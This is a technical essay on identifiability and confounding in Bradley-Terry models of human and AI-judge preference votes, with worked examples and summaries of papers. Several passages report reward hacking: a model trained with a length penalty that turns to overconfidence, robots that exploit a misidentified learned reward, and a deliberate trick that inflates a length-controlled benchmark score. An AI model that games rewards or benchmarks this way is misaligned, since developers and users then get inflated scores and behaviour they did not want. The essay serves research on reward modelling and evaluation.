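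In *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2024) prove that if a model already has a score for each competitor, adding traits that stay constant for each competitor never increases the maximum likelihood. Standard criteria that weigh fit against the number of coefficients will therefore never favour adding such traits.

### The rank condition

Dong and colleagues also give the exact condition under which the votes determine every score and coefficient. The condition concerns the table the analyst enters into the logistic regression, with one column for each language model and one for each factor.

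| Vote | X | Y | Z | Closing question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| X against Z | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Y against Z | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The rank of this table is the number of columns that remain after we remove every column that we can calculate from the others by adding and subtracting multiples of them. With *n* language models and *d* factors, the condition is

rank = *n* + *d* − 1

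The −1 allows for the free zero point. In the example the rank would have to be 3, but it is only 2, because Z's column is the negative of the sum of X's and Y's, and the closing-question column is a copy of X's. More votes between the same language models would only repeat these rows, so they would not raise the rank.

The condition has three parts:

- The comparisons must connect all the language models, directly or through others.
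- No factor's column may be a combination of other factors' columns. An analyst who includes total words, words in lists and words outside lists breaks this rule.
- No combination of factor columns may equal a combination of language-model columns. The closing question breaks this rule.

*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) gives an equivalent condition for a model that fixes one competitor's score at zero.

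The rank condition depends on which pairs were compared and on the factor differences, but not on which response won. If the response with fewer errors won every vote in a small dataset, the coefficient for errors would have no finite estimate, just as an unbeaten language model has no finite score. Dong and colleagues extend Ford's condition to cover such cases. More votes do help here, because a response with more errors will eventually win.

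### Fan and colleagues' constraint

Researchers sometimes want a coefficient for a constant trait anyway. In *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, Fan, Hou and Yu (2022) study a BTL model with constant traits such as a university's student-to-professor ratio. They obtain a single answer by requiring the own scores to add up to zero and be uncorrelated with every trait. For a yes-or-no trait, competitors with and without the trait must therefore have the same average own score.

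In the example, X's total is 0.9 and the average total of Y and Z is 0.2, so the constraint gives the closing question a coefficient of 0.7. Fan and colleagues interpret the trait term as the part of the scores that the traits capture, and the own scores as the part the traits cannot explain. This summary is accurate, because the language model with the habit does score 0.7 more than the average of those without it. But the constraint is a convention. It attributes all of X's advantage over that average to the closing question, including any part that comes from something else. No vote supports the assumption that X would score 0.2 without its question.

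Other rules give other coefficients for the same votes:

| Rule | Coefficient for the closing question |
|---|---|
| Penalise large factor coefficients but not large scores | 0 |
| Slightly penalise the squares of all scores and coefficients | 0.28 |
| Leave out the own scores (with equal votes on each pair) | 0.69 |
| Fan and colleagues' constraint | 0.70 |

Some statistical software penalises squared coefficients by default, so an analyst can get 0.28 without knowing she has chosen a rule. Leaving out the language models' own scores satisfies the rank condition, but only by assuming that the three models are equal apart from the closing question. That assumption fits the votes slightly worse because it implies that Y and Z are evenly matched.

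### Variation within a language model's responses

To find out how the closing question affects votes, the analyst needs some responses from X that lack it. If X beats Y in 65% of votes when it asks a question and in 55% when it does not, the log-odds are 0.62 and 0.20. The coefficient is the difference, 0.42, whatever the two models' own scores are. The votes now determine the coefficient, but it may be confounded, because X may ask questions mainly on prompts it answers well.

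Fang and colleagues call traits that stay constant static covariates, and traits that change between comparisons dynamic covariates. In sport, a player's physique is roughly static and home advantage is dynamic. For chatbots, the developer is static, while response length is dynamic because it varies by prompt.

Many factors partly reflect a language model's habits. Yan explains the rank condition by splitting each factor's column into a part that the language-model columns can reproduce and a remainder. Only the remainder helps to determine the coefficient. Suppose that language model X's responses average 300 words and language model Y's average 200. If X writes 350 words on some prompt and Y writes 210, the difference is 140 words. About 100 of those words reflect the models' usual difference in length, and only the other 40 help to determine the coefficient for length.

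This matters for Arena's style control, whose regression gives each language model a score. Its length coefficient comes almost entirely from responses that are longer or shorter than usual for the language model that wrote them. Arena uses the same coefficient to adjust the scores of language models that usually write long responses, which assumes that habitual and occasional extra length affect votes equally. Arena's votes cannot test this assumption, because any separate effect of a language model's usual length would be constant for that model and so indistinguishable from the rest of its score.

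Dong and colleagues also explain why variation matters by adding up differences around a loop, from X to Y to Z and back to X. Score gaps always add up to zero around the loop, and so do differences in a constant trait. But X's response might be 50 words longer than Y's in one vote, Y's 50 words longer than Z's in another, and Z's 50 words longer than X's in a third. These differences add up to 150 words, so no set of scores can reproduce them.

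Passing the rank condition does not guarantee a useful estimate. Suppose that three language models always write 100, 200 and 400 tokens. Arena divides each difference in length by the pair's total length, which gives 0.33 for the first and second models, 0.33 for the second and third, and 0.60 for the first and third. The two smaller fractions add up to 0.67 instead of 0.60, so the condition holds even though no model varies its length. The coefficient estimate then depends on that discrepancy of 0.07, which exists only because of Arena's formula. To estimate the coefficient as precisely as if the fractions varied freely with a standard deviation of 0.3, the analyst would need roughly 180 times as many votes.

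### More factors than votes

The rank of a table cannot exceed its number of rows. The condition therefore fails whenever there are more factors than votes, as Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*. With 20,000 votes, an analyst could not estimate a separate coefficient for each of the 65,000 features in the larger autoencoder reward model described earlier.

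Liu and colleagues show that the votes can determine the coefficients if only a few factors matter, even if nobody knows which. If at most five factors have nonzero coefficients, the rank condition needs to hold only for every set of up to ten factors. The limit is ten because two competing explanations could each use a different five, and the votes must be enough to distinguish them. To find the few factors that matter, the method penalises coefficients for their size, which sets most of them to exactly zero.

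The assumption that few factors matter may be wrong for chatbot responses, where many small things could affect a vote. It also does not help with traits that are constant for each model. The models' own scores can reproduce the effect of such a trait, so the votes cannot determine every coefficient in a set of factors that includes it. Because the method penalises factor coefficients but not own scores, it would give the closing question a coefficient of zero, however much voters liked it.

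### Noise sets the unit

Two groups of voters can value everything in the same way and still produce different coefficients. Suppose that voters compare responses by how much they value them, but that distraction or haste adds some random noise to each judgement. Then

P(A beats B) = logistic function of [(value of A − value of B) ÷ size of the noise]

Each coefficient is the factor's effect on value divided by the size of the noise. In this invented example, both groups think that one error cancels out 200 useful words, but the hurried voters are twice as noisy:

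| | Careful voters | Hurried voters |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the noise | 1 | 2 |
| Coefficient for one more error | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Coefficient for 100 more words | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Win rate with one error fewer, otherwise equal | 69% | 60% |
| Extra words that offset one error | 200 | 200 |

The coefficient for errors is −0.8 for unhurried voters and −0.4 for hurried ones. Hurried voters may be twice as noisy, or they may care half as much about everything, and the votes fit both explanations equally well. The coefficients therefore don't show that hurried voters mind errors half as much. Knox and colleagues make the same point about reward models, where scaling up all the rewards by the same factor has the same effect as reducing the noise.

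If voters always chose the response they valued more, their votes could not determine the size of the coefficients, because advantages of 0.1 and 10 would both win every time. Knox and colleagues prove that without noise in the choices, the standard model of reward learning may fail to recover a reward function equivalent to the original, even from unlimited choices.

Noise may also account for part of the difference that Li and colleagues found between people and GPT-4-Turbo. The human coefficient was 45% of GPT-4-Turbo's for severe errors and 31% for moderate errors. If people differed only in being noisier, the two percentages would be equal. Chance could explain the gap between them, because the human coefficient for moderate errors was only 0.10 and 5,240 votes leave it uncertain. People may therefore weigh severe errors against moderate ones much as GPT-4-Turbo does, but vote less consistently.

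### Omitting an independent factor

Leaving out a factor can shrink the coefficients of the other factors, even if it is unrelated to them. Suppose a friendly tone adds 1.0 to the log-odds of winning. Accuracy, which the analyst has not measured, adds or subtracts 2 equally often, regardless of tone.

| Accuracy | Win rate with equal tone | Win rate when friendlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | +7.2 points |
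| Subtracts 2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | +15.0 points |
| Average | 50.0% | 61.1% | +11.1 points |

The analyst sees only the average win rate of 61.1%, which is 0.45 in log-odds, so she estimates a coefficient of 0.45 when the true effect is 1.0. Her estimate is too low because accuracy largely decides most of these comparisons, so tone changes fewer results than it would if the responses were equally accurate. This isn't confounding, since friendlier responses are no more accurate than others.

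The coefficient of 0.45 is right for predicting votes from tone alone, but too small for predicting them when we also know which response is more accurate. In ordinary linear regression, by contrast, leaving out an independent factor would not change the coefficient.

The shrinkage is serious only when the omitted factor has a large effect. If the factor added or subtracted only 0.249, which was Arena's 2024 coefficient for length, the estimate for tone would fall from 1.0 to 0.99. Shrinkage also cannot explain why Movva and colleagues found a larger coefficient for Markdown than LMSYS did. Movva and colleagues left the language models' scores out of their regression, and that omission alone would have made their coefficient smaller.

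### Comparisons that remain valid

Ratios of coefficients from the same fit are safer to compare than the coefficients themselves. A difference in noise alone doesn't change a ratio, such as the 200 words that offset an error, and omitting an independent factor changes it only slightly. If a second factor in the tone example had a true effect of 0.5, its estimate would be 0.21, and the ratio between the two estimates would be 2.1 instead of the true 2. Both coefficients must first be in natural units, such as words or errors, because the standard deviation of length can differ between datasets.

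Win-rate changes are also comparable between two fits to the same votes if the analyst averages them over the actual pairs. When she adds measured accuracy to the fit, the coefficient for tone rises from 0.45 to 1.0, but the average gain from a friendlier tone is still 11.1 points. Converting the coefficient of 1.0 as though every contest were even would give 23 points.

A response with one fewer error wins 69% of the votes from the careful group and 60% from the other group, and a developer may need to know that. But this difference in win rates doesn't show whether the two groups would trade errors for length at the same rate. Comparing each group's ratio of error and length coefficients would show that.

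### Correlated tastes

The BTL model assumes that a voter's random leaning towards one response is independent of her leaning towards another. Real tastes are often correlated. For example, someone who likes one formal response more than most people do will probably like others too. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) ask whether votes could reveal such correlations. They assume that the values people place on responses are normally distributed and can be correlated in any way.

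For three or more responses, pairwise votes provably cannot determine the responses' average values and correlations, because infinitely many combinations predict the same win rate for every pair. Counting the unknowns for three responses suggests why. There are two gaps between average values and three numbers that describe how the differences between responses vary. Fixing the overall scale removes one unknown, leaving four, but there are only three win rates to determine them.

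In the simplest case, all the responses have the same average value. Every pair then splits 50–50, whatever the correlations. Choices among three responses do depend on them:

| Correlation between A and B (C independent) | Each pair | A is best of three | B is best of three | C is best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 45% |

When A and B are nearly interchangeable, they split their supporters and C gains, much as in the red bus/blue bus problem. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices are enough to recover the averages and correlations, once the analyst has fixed the zero and the scale. They use the win rates of pairs and triples to calculate how often voters would rank three responses in each order. These frequencies determine the correlations within each triple, and combining triples that share responses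 gives the correlations for the whole set.

The proof concerns only the overall win rate for each pair. If one person votes on several pairs and her tastes stay the same, her votes reveal part of her ranking, which contains more information than the win rates do. A site that collects one anonymous vote at a time loses that information, and asking voters to choose from three responses would recover it.

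### Unequal disagreement

Some responses also divide opinion more than others. A joke may delight half the voters and annoy the rest, while a plain answer gets a similar reaction from everyone. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that give each response an average value and a standard deviation, which measures how much voters disagree about it. When two responses are compared, the win rate depends on the difference between their averages divided by √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations. Doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the win rates the same, so votes alone cannot determine how large the disagreement is.

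They solve this with two anchors, which are fixed levels of quality. A label records whether a response reaches each one. Suppose the levels are "acceptable", set at 0, and "good", set at 1:

| | Plain answer | Joke |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that say at least acceptable | 84% | 69% |
| Share of labels that say good | 50% | 50% |
| Average value | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2 |

Half the labels for each response are "good", so both responses have an average value of 1. For the plain answer, 84% of the labels are at least "acceptable". In a normal distribution, 84% of values lie above the point one standard deviation below the average, so the cutoff for "acceptable", at 0, is one standard deviation below 1, and the standard deviation is 1. For the joke, 69% of the labels are at least "acceptable", which puts the same cutoff half a standard deviation below the average, so the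 standard deviation is 2.

A BTL model can represent this disagreement only as a smaller gap between scores. Against a third response with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the plain answer wins 76% of votes and the joke 67%. From these results, BTL gives the plain answer a score 0.43 higher than the joke's and predicts that it would win 61% of votes between the two, when they would actually split the votes evenly. If jokes generally divide opinion, their coefficient can come out too low even though voters value them as highly as plain answers on average.

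The proof assumes that the labels measure the same values as the votes. Fang and colleagues did not have enough such labels, so they made them by splitting scores from other reward models or from judges, such as language models, at two cut-off points. Standard deviations estimated from these labels may reflect variation in those scores as well as disagreement among voters.

### Signs in a fitted model

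Accuracy in predicting new votes is not a reliable warning, because most of these problems leave the predictions unchanged. An analyst has to look for other signs:

| Undetermined quantity | What the analyst may see |
|---|---|
| Zero point | All scores shift by the same amount when she changes the reference model. |
| Zero point for each prompt | Two training runs of a reward model agree on the gaps between responses to the same prompt, but not on which prompts get high rewards. |
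| Effect of a constant trait | The coefficient changes with the type of penalty, while the predicted win rates stay the same. Adding the trait does not improve the fit. |
| Size of the noise | One group's coefficients are all smaller than another's by about the same proportion. |
| Strong independent factor left out | Other coefficients move away from zero when she adds the factor. |
| Unequal disagreement | Responses that divide voters do better or worse against each other than their scores predict. |
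| Correlated tastes | Possibly nothing, as long as voters only compare pairs. |

An almost constant factor shows up as a wide margin of error on its coefficient. The analyst can check for this by regressing the factor differences on the language-model columns and the other factors. If these leave only 4% of the variation unexplained, the margin of error is about five times as wide as it would be if the factor varied independently of them.

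A researcher needs several votes on the same pair of responses to detect a strong factor that nobody has measured. In the tone example, the fitted model predicts that the friendlier response wins 61% of votes in every pair. With many voters per pair, she would find that it wins about 95% of votes in half the pairs and about 27% in the other half. With one vote per pair, she could not distinguish this split from voters caring less about tone.

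## Confounding between factors, prompts and voters

Even when the votes determine a factor's coefficient, it may not measure the factor's effect on votes. In the 100 invented votes from earlier, the longer response won 68 times only because it was usually the accurate one. An analyst who measured only length would estimate its coefficient at 0.75, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 1.17. With 10,000 votes in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to 0.71 to 0.80, but making a response longer still wouldn't win it more votes.

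Researchers can create such a coefficient on purpose. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a test that adds the same sycophantic phrase, which no voter saw, to the start of 80% of the winning responses in Anthropic's votes and 20% of the losing ones. If the additions are independent, only the winner has the phrase in 64% of pairs, and only the loser has it in 4%. A BTL fit on the phrase alone would give it a coefficient of ln(64/4), or 2.77, which means a 94% win rate against responses without it.

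### Mislabelled controls

If the analyst adds accuracy to the regression and every label is right, the coefficient is 0 for length and 1.39 for accuracy. Suppose instead that the labeller marks the inaccurate response as the accurate one in 15% of pairs, at random. This rate is realistic, since the people who checked GPT-4-Turbo's labels for Li and colleagues agreed with 85% of the errors it had detected.

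We can sort the pairs by label. In each sum below, the first number comes from the 80 pairs in which the longer response really is the accurate one, and the second comes from the other 20.

| Label | Pairs | Wins for the longer response | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is accurate | 68 + 3 = 71 | 54.4 + 0.6 = 55 | ln(55/16) = 1.23 |
| Longer response is inaccurate | 12 + 17 = 29 | 9.6 + 3.4 = 13 | ln(13/16) = −0.21 |

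The first log-odds equal the sum of the length and accuracy coefficients, and the second equal the length coefficient minus the accuracy coefficient. The length coefficient is therefore (1.23 − 0.21)/2 = 0.51, and the accuracy coefficient is (1.23 + 0.21)/2 = 0.72. Controlling for the accuracy label still leaves length with about two-thirds of its false coefficient. Among pairs with the same label, the longer response is still more likely to be the accurate one, so length contains information about accuracy that the label doesn't capture.

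| Pairs mislabelled | Length coefficient | Accuracy coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.39 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| 15% | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0 |

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation with a similar result. A hidden variable, user engagement, affects both the quality of a response and its length, but length itself has no effect on preference. A regression on length and estimated quality still gave length a weight of about 0.53.

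An analyst who knows the error rate from a hand-checked sample can correct for it. With a rate of 15%, the true number of pairs in which the longer response is accurate is (0.85 × 71 − 0.15 × 29)/0.70 = 80, and the true number of wins in those pairs is (0.85 × 55 − 0.15 × 13)/0.70 = 64. These are the original figures, so the regression again gives coefficients of 0 for length and 1.39 for accuracy.

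The correction works only if the errors don't depend on length or on the vote. Suppose instead that the labeller tends to mistake length for accuracy. It makes no errors when the longer response is accurate, but mislabels 10 of the 20 other pairs. The coefficients are then −0.19 for length and 1.20 for accuracy. Voters appear to dislike long responses, although only the labeller is biased about length. A hand check should therefore measure error rates separately for longer and shorter responses, as well as overall.

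### Mediators and over-control

Even if every label were correct, researchers would still have to choose which factors to control for, and that choice can change the coefficients. Suppose that including a worked example makes a response 150 words longer, that each extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning, and that the example adds another 0.1 apart from its effect on length. If responses with and without examples are otherwise alike, a regression that omits length gives the example a coefficient of 0.4, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 60%. A regression that includes length gives it a coefficient of 0.1, which would raise the chance to only 52.5%.

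Both numbers are correct. A developer deciding whether to add worked examples needs the 0.4, because adding them will also make the responses longer. The 0.1 comes from comparing a response that has an example with an equally long one that uses those 150 words for something else.

Controlling for a mediator can also make a harmless factor look harmful. Suppose that worked examples don't affect votes, but thoroughness, which is unmeasured, adds 1.0 to the log-odds. Each adds 150 words to a response, and they occur independently. If two responses are equally long and only one has an example, the other must be the thorough one, so it wins 73% of the votes. A regression that includes length therefore gives worked examples a coefficient of −1.0. Without length, their coefficient is zero, which is correct.

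*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) acknowledges that controlling for length, topic or genre changes what a study measures. For creative writing, it lists 70 variables as spurious, including short paragraphs and the number of dialogue marks. The paper notes that subtracting their influence also removes any real quality correlated with them. For instance, a good writer may use short paragraphs for effect. The paper uses the controls anyway because without them a spurious variable might explain its results.

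### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) makes an influential argument for removing the effect of length. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo votes between a language model's response and a fixed baseline response, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator" between the language model and the vote, and ask what the win rate would be if the two responses were equally long.

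Their regression has three parts:

log-odds that the model beats the baseline = difference in scores + length coefficient × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + instruction-difficulty term

The tanh function levels off, so very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. It equals 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation and 0.96 for two. The last term adjusts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted win rates over all 805 instructions. This raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose responses were about two-thirds as long as the baseline's, from 29.0% to 40.4%.

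Their best evidence for the adjustment comes from telling the same language model to be brief or detailed:

| GPT-4 Turbo's instruction | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

A developer could gain 14 points on the ordinary benchmark with one line of instructions, but less than two points after the adjustment. The adjustment also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 language models, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

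But a response with "as much detail as possible" may be more useful. The test doesn't show whether the judge was rewarding useful detail or padding, and the adjustment treats both as undesirable. The closer match with Arena suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gives length more weight than Arena's voters do, but those voters may still give it some weight. At the time, Arena did not adjust its ranking for style, and length later turned out to have the largest style coefficient in its votes. Dubois and colleagues call equal length a simplifying assumption. It is reasonable for a leaderboard with an automatic judge that developers can exploit, but less reasonable for finding out why people prefer a response.

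A developer can also deliberately create a confounder that distorts the regression's results. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except where the response was much better than the baseline's and about equally long. The short responses lost, so the regression attributed their losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large length coefficients reduced the adjusted win rate to 12.2%.

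Removing length from a reward can have side effects even if length deserves no credit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for each token. Its responses became shorter but expressed more confidence, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues explain that features such as length and confidence are correlated with each other and with quality, so a model that can no longer raise its reward through one may do so through another. They prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot detect this shift, because it appears only in responses written by the newly trained model.

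### When a win rate is an effect

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which votes do measure effects. They start from potential votes. For every prompt and pair of responses, each person has a vote she would cast if she saw them, although she sees only a few. Three assumptions connect these potential votes to the data:

- Consistency: the recorded vote is the one that the person would cast on the recorded prompt and responses. This could fail if a page displayed only half of a response and the dataset contained all of it.
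- Unconfoundedness: the prompt and responses a person sees are unrelated to how she would vote on any pair. Assigning them at random ensures this.
- Overlap: every prompt and pair of responses has some chance of appearing.

Under these assumptions, the rate at which one response beats another among the people who saw the pair is the same as it would be if everyone had voted on it. The log-odds of that win rate equal the first response's reward minus the second's.

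Real votes can't cover every possible text, and most pairs appear only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited number of latent factors summarise everything in the texts that affects votes. Some factors belong to the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task. Others belong to the response, such as its length, or to both together, such as whether the response follows the prompt's instructions. Under this assumption, the data need to contain every combination of factors, but not every text.

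This makes the problem manageable, but it adds the assumption that the list of factors is complete. An analyst who interprets the coefficients for length, lists and accuracy as effects assumes that no other influence on votes is correlated with these factors.

Under the same assumptions, the analyst can define the effect of a single factor as the win rate of a response that has the factor against an otherwise equal response that lacks it, averaged over combinations of the other factors. She has to choose how to weight those combinations, for example equally or by how often they occur in her data, and the result depends on that choice.

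The prompt's factors are the same for both responses, but they still matter if they change the effect of another factor. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal story, so the same cut might improve a summary and spoil a story. A single coefficient for conciseness averages the two effects, and can be close to zero even if conciseness matters a lot in both.

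### Factors that rarely conflict

Some combinations of factors appear in the data but are rare, so overlap is limited. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that few responses are both complete and succinct, and that chatbots rarely answer work-related questions in an informal tone. If two factors nearly always favour the same response, the evidence about which one matters has to come from the few pairs in which they conflict.

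To measure the consequences, they used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated the votes themselves by computing a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and choosing the response with the higher reward. They then trained BTL reward models on four sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations between the two factors. The training data included the votes and embeddings of the texts, but not the scores.

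The table shows how often each reward model picked the winner in new pairs like those in its training data, and in pairs where the two factors conflicted. The second column uses the paper's formula for normally distributed factors, ½ − arcsin(correlation)/π.

| Correlation in training | Share of pairs in conflict | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
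| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changes, so a developer who tested only on those pairs would not notice the problem. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is the most typical of ordinary data.

The correlation explains only part of the 9.8-point gap in the last row. Even without correlation, the reward model is 4.8 points worse on conflicting pairs, probably because the two factors partly cancel and leave a smaller difference to detect. The correlation itself accounts for the fall from 64.5% to 57.8%. It makes informative pairs scarce but does not eliminate them, so more data of the same kind would eventually help.

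### Voters who write their own prompts

On Arena and in many other datasets, the person who votes also wrote the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say earlier work on preference learning had not addressed the confounding this can cause. They give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, get responses full of jargon and may also like jargon more than other people do.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose one voter in ten is an expert, but experts write nine in ten of the prompts that lead to a choice between a technical response and a plain one. Experts choose the technical response 70% of the time, and other voters choose it 30% of the time.

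- In the site's data, the technical response wins 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% of votes, a coefficient of 0.66.
- If everyone voted on the same pairs, it would win 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 30% = 34%, a coefficient of −0.66.

A developer who relied on the first figure and made every response more technical would displease most users. Recording whether each voter is an expert and analysing experts and non-experts separately would solve the problem, as long as some non-experts also voted on technical responses.

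Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's second experiment shows what happens when the type of prompt and the voter's objective coincide. Anthropic's HH-RLHF data have two parts. In one, people wrote ordinary requests and voted for the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which the dataset records as the loser. Each type of prompt therefore always comes with the same voting objective. Other researchers had added synthetic votes for the missing combinations, such as votes for the more harmless response to an ordinary request. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these to vary how often prompt type and objective coincided in training sets of 30,000 votes each.

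They compared three reward models, all of which used the voter's objective. The base model took the objective as an extra input. The multihead model had a shared first stage and a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model was also trained to make its first stage useless for predicting the objective, which discourages it from relying on the type of prompt. The table shows their accuracy on mismatched cases, where the prompt came from one part and the objective from the other.

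| Training votes in which prompt type and objective match | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

When the two always matched in training, every model scored 64% to 68% on matched cases but below 55% on mismatched ones. The most elaborate of the three methods did worst in this setting, but it did best when 3,000 of the 30,000 training votes were mismatched. Better methods therefore still need some overlap in the training data, though they can make good use of a little.

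The experiment makes the problem easier than it usually is, because the reward models were given each voter's objective. The people who run a site like Arena don't know whether a visitor is testing a chatbot's safety or looking for a recipe. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking voters for their reasons, using background information about them, or giving people prompts at random instead of letting them write their own.

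### Relevance and the sustainability coefficient

The win-rate change of −34 points for sustainability in Community Alignment probably reflects confounding with the prompt. Movva and colleagues found that the losing responses mostly brought up the environment when it had little to do with the request.

The dataset's design makes it likely that some responses raise a topic that doesn't fit the prompt, because a single language model had to write four responses expressing diverse values to every prompt. On a prompt about cutting household emissions, all four would probably discuss sustainability, so they would differ little on that factor and the votes would add little to its coefficient. The pairs that differ more on sustainability come mostly from prompts where the topic is out of place. The prompt therefore affects both how much the responses differ on the factor and how people vote.

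Suppose sustainability is irrelevant in 90% of the pairs where only one response emphasises it, and that response wins 30% of those votes. In the other 10%, sustainability is relevant and the response wins 60%. Overall, the response wins 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 33% to its opponent's 67%, a win-rate change of −34 points. The real result is therefore compatible with voters who like sustainability advice when they have asked for it. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to penalise the topic even then.

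Other features in the same votes support this explanation and suggest that voters disliked digressions in general. The win-rate change was +36 points for responses that gave concrete suggestions without turning the question into an ethical or social critique, and −25 points for responses that offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details.

Voters' opinions probably mattered too. The sustainability coefficient differed between political groups by more than chance would explain. Individual voters' coefficients averaged −0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.22, which would make the coefficient positive for about one voter in ten.

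*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, says that the dataset should help AI systems represent diverse preferences. A developer who took the −34 points as a judgement on environmental values would defeat that purpose.

### Causal confusion in learned rewards

Researchers call it causal confusion when a reward model predicts votes from something that does not cause them. Such a model can go badly wrong when a system is trained to maximise its scores. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots for which the true reward is known. They used that reward to generate 52,326 preferences between pairs of robot movements, trained a BTL reward model on them, and then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

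| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples showed a spoon approaching the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further in that direction instead of reducing its distance to the mouth. Moving forward also reduces that distance, but only until the spoon reaches the mouth. After training, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The learned reward was higher for this than for the correct behaviour, so the fault was in the reward and not in the robot's training. Tien and colleagues improved the reaching robot by removing inputs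 that did not affect the true reward, such as joint angles.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tested whether more preferences would help, again with simulated robots. As the number of preferences rose from 200 to 2,000, standard methods improved slightly and then levelled off. The paper attributes this to their growing reliance on spurious features. A method that also learned from stated reasons kept improving with more data.

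*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) summarises an analysis by Moya and colleagues of how a factor that doesn't affect votes gains weight when developers train a chatbot directly on those votes. This can happen because winners have more of the factor on average than losers, or because the factor is correlated with something that does affect votes. Moya and colleagues' remedy, tie training, adds pairs of responses with equal content but different style and picks the winner of each pair at random.

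Suppose we add 900 pairs of equally accurate responses that differ in length to the 100-vote example, and decide each by tossing a coin. The longer response then wins 518 of 1,000 votes, so the length coefficient in a model with no other factors falls from 0.75 to 0.07. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) refines the method by choosing the ties that most reduce reliance on the spurious factor.

These methods are useful to a developer who has already decided that length should not count. They can't show whether voters care about length, because the votes assigned by coin toss would push the length coefficient towards zero even if voters did care. Collecting real votes on such pairs would answer that question.

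### Checking for confounding

The simplest check is to add and remove controls and see how much the coefficient changes. Arena's coefficient for lists fell sharply when LMSYS added length. But Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters' dislike of responses that avoid sexual content persisted when they controlled for refusals, and stayed the same when they removed the 8.8% of pairs with an explicit refusal, so refusals are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A stable coefficient is reassuring only if the labels for the control are accurate. If half the pairs were mislabelled, controlling for accuracy would leave the length coefficient at exactly 0.75.

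The analyst can check overlap by counting the pairs in which two factors conflict. The 100-vote example has 20 such pairs, which is enough to separate the effects of accuracy and length but leaves wide margins of error. If voters write their own prompts, she should repeat the count for each type of voter and prompt, because a dataset may have many such pairs in total but none within a group.

Comparing strata means estimating the coefficient separately in different parts of the data. If sustainability has a negative coefficient on fashion prompts and a positive one on prompts about energy use, the average describes neither group. Small strata give unreliable results. Dubois and colleagues tested a "length-balanced" win rate, which averages two results, one for responses longer than the baseline's and one for shorter responses. Cutting GPT-4's bad responses short left one stratum with only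 a few, unusually good responses, which raised this win rate by 40.8 points. The win rate from their regression rose by 8.5 points.

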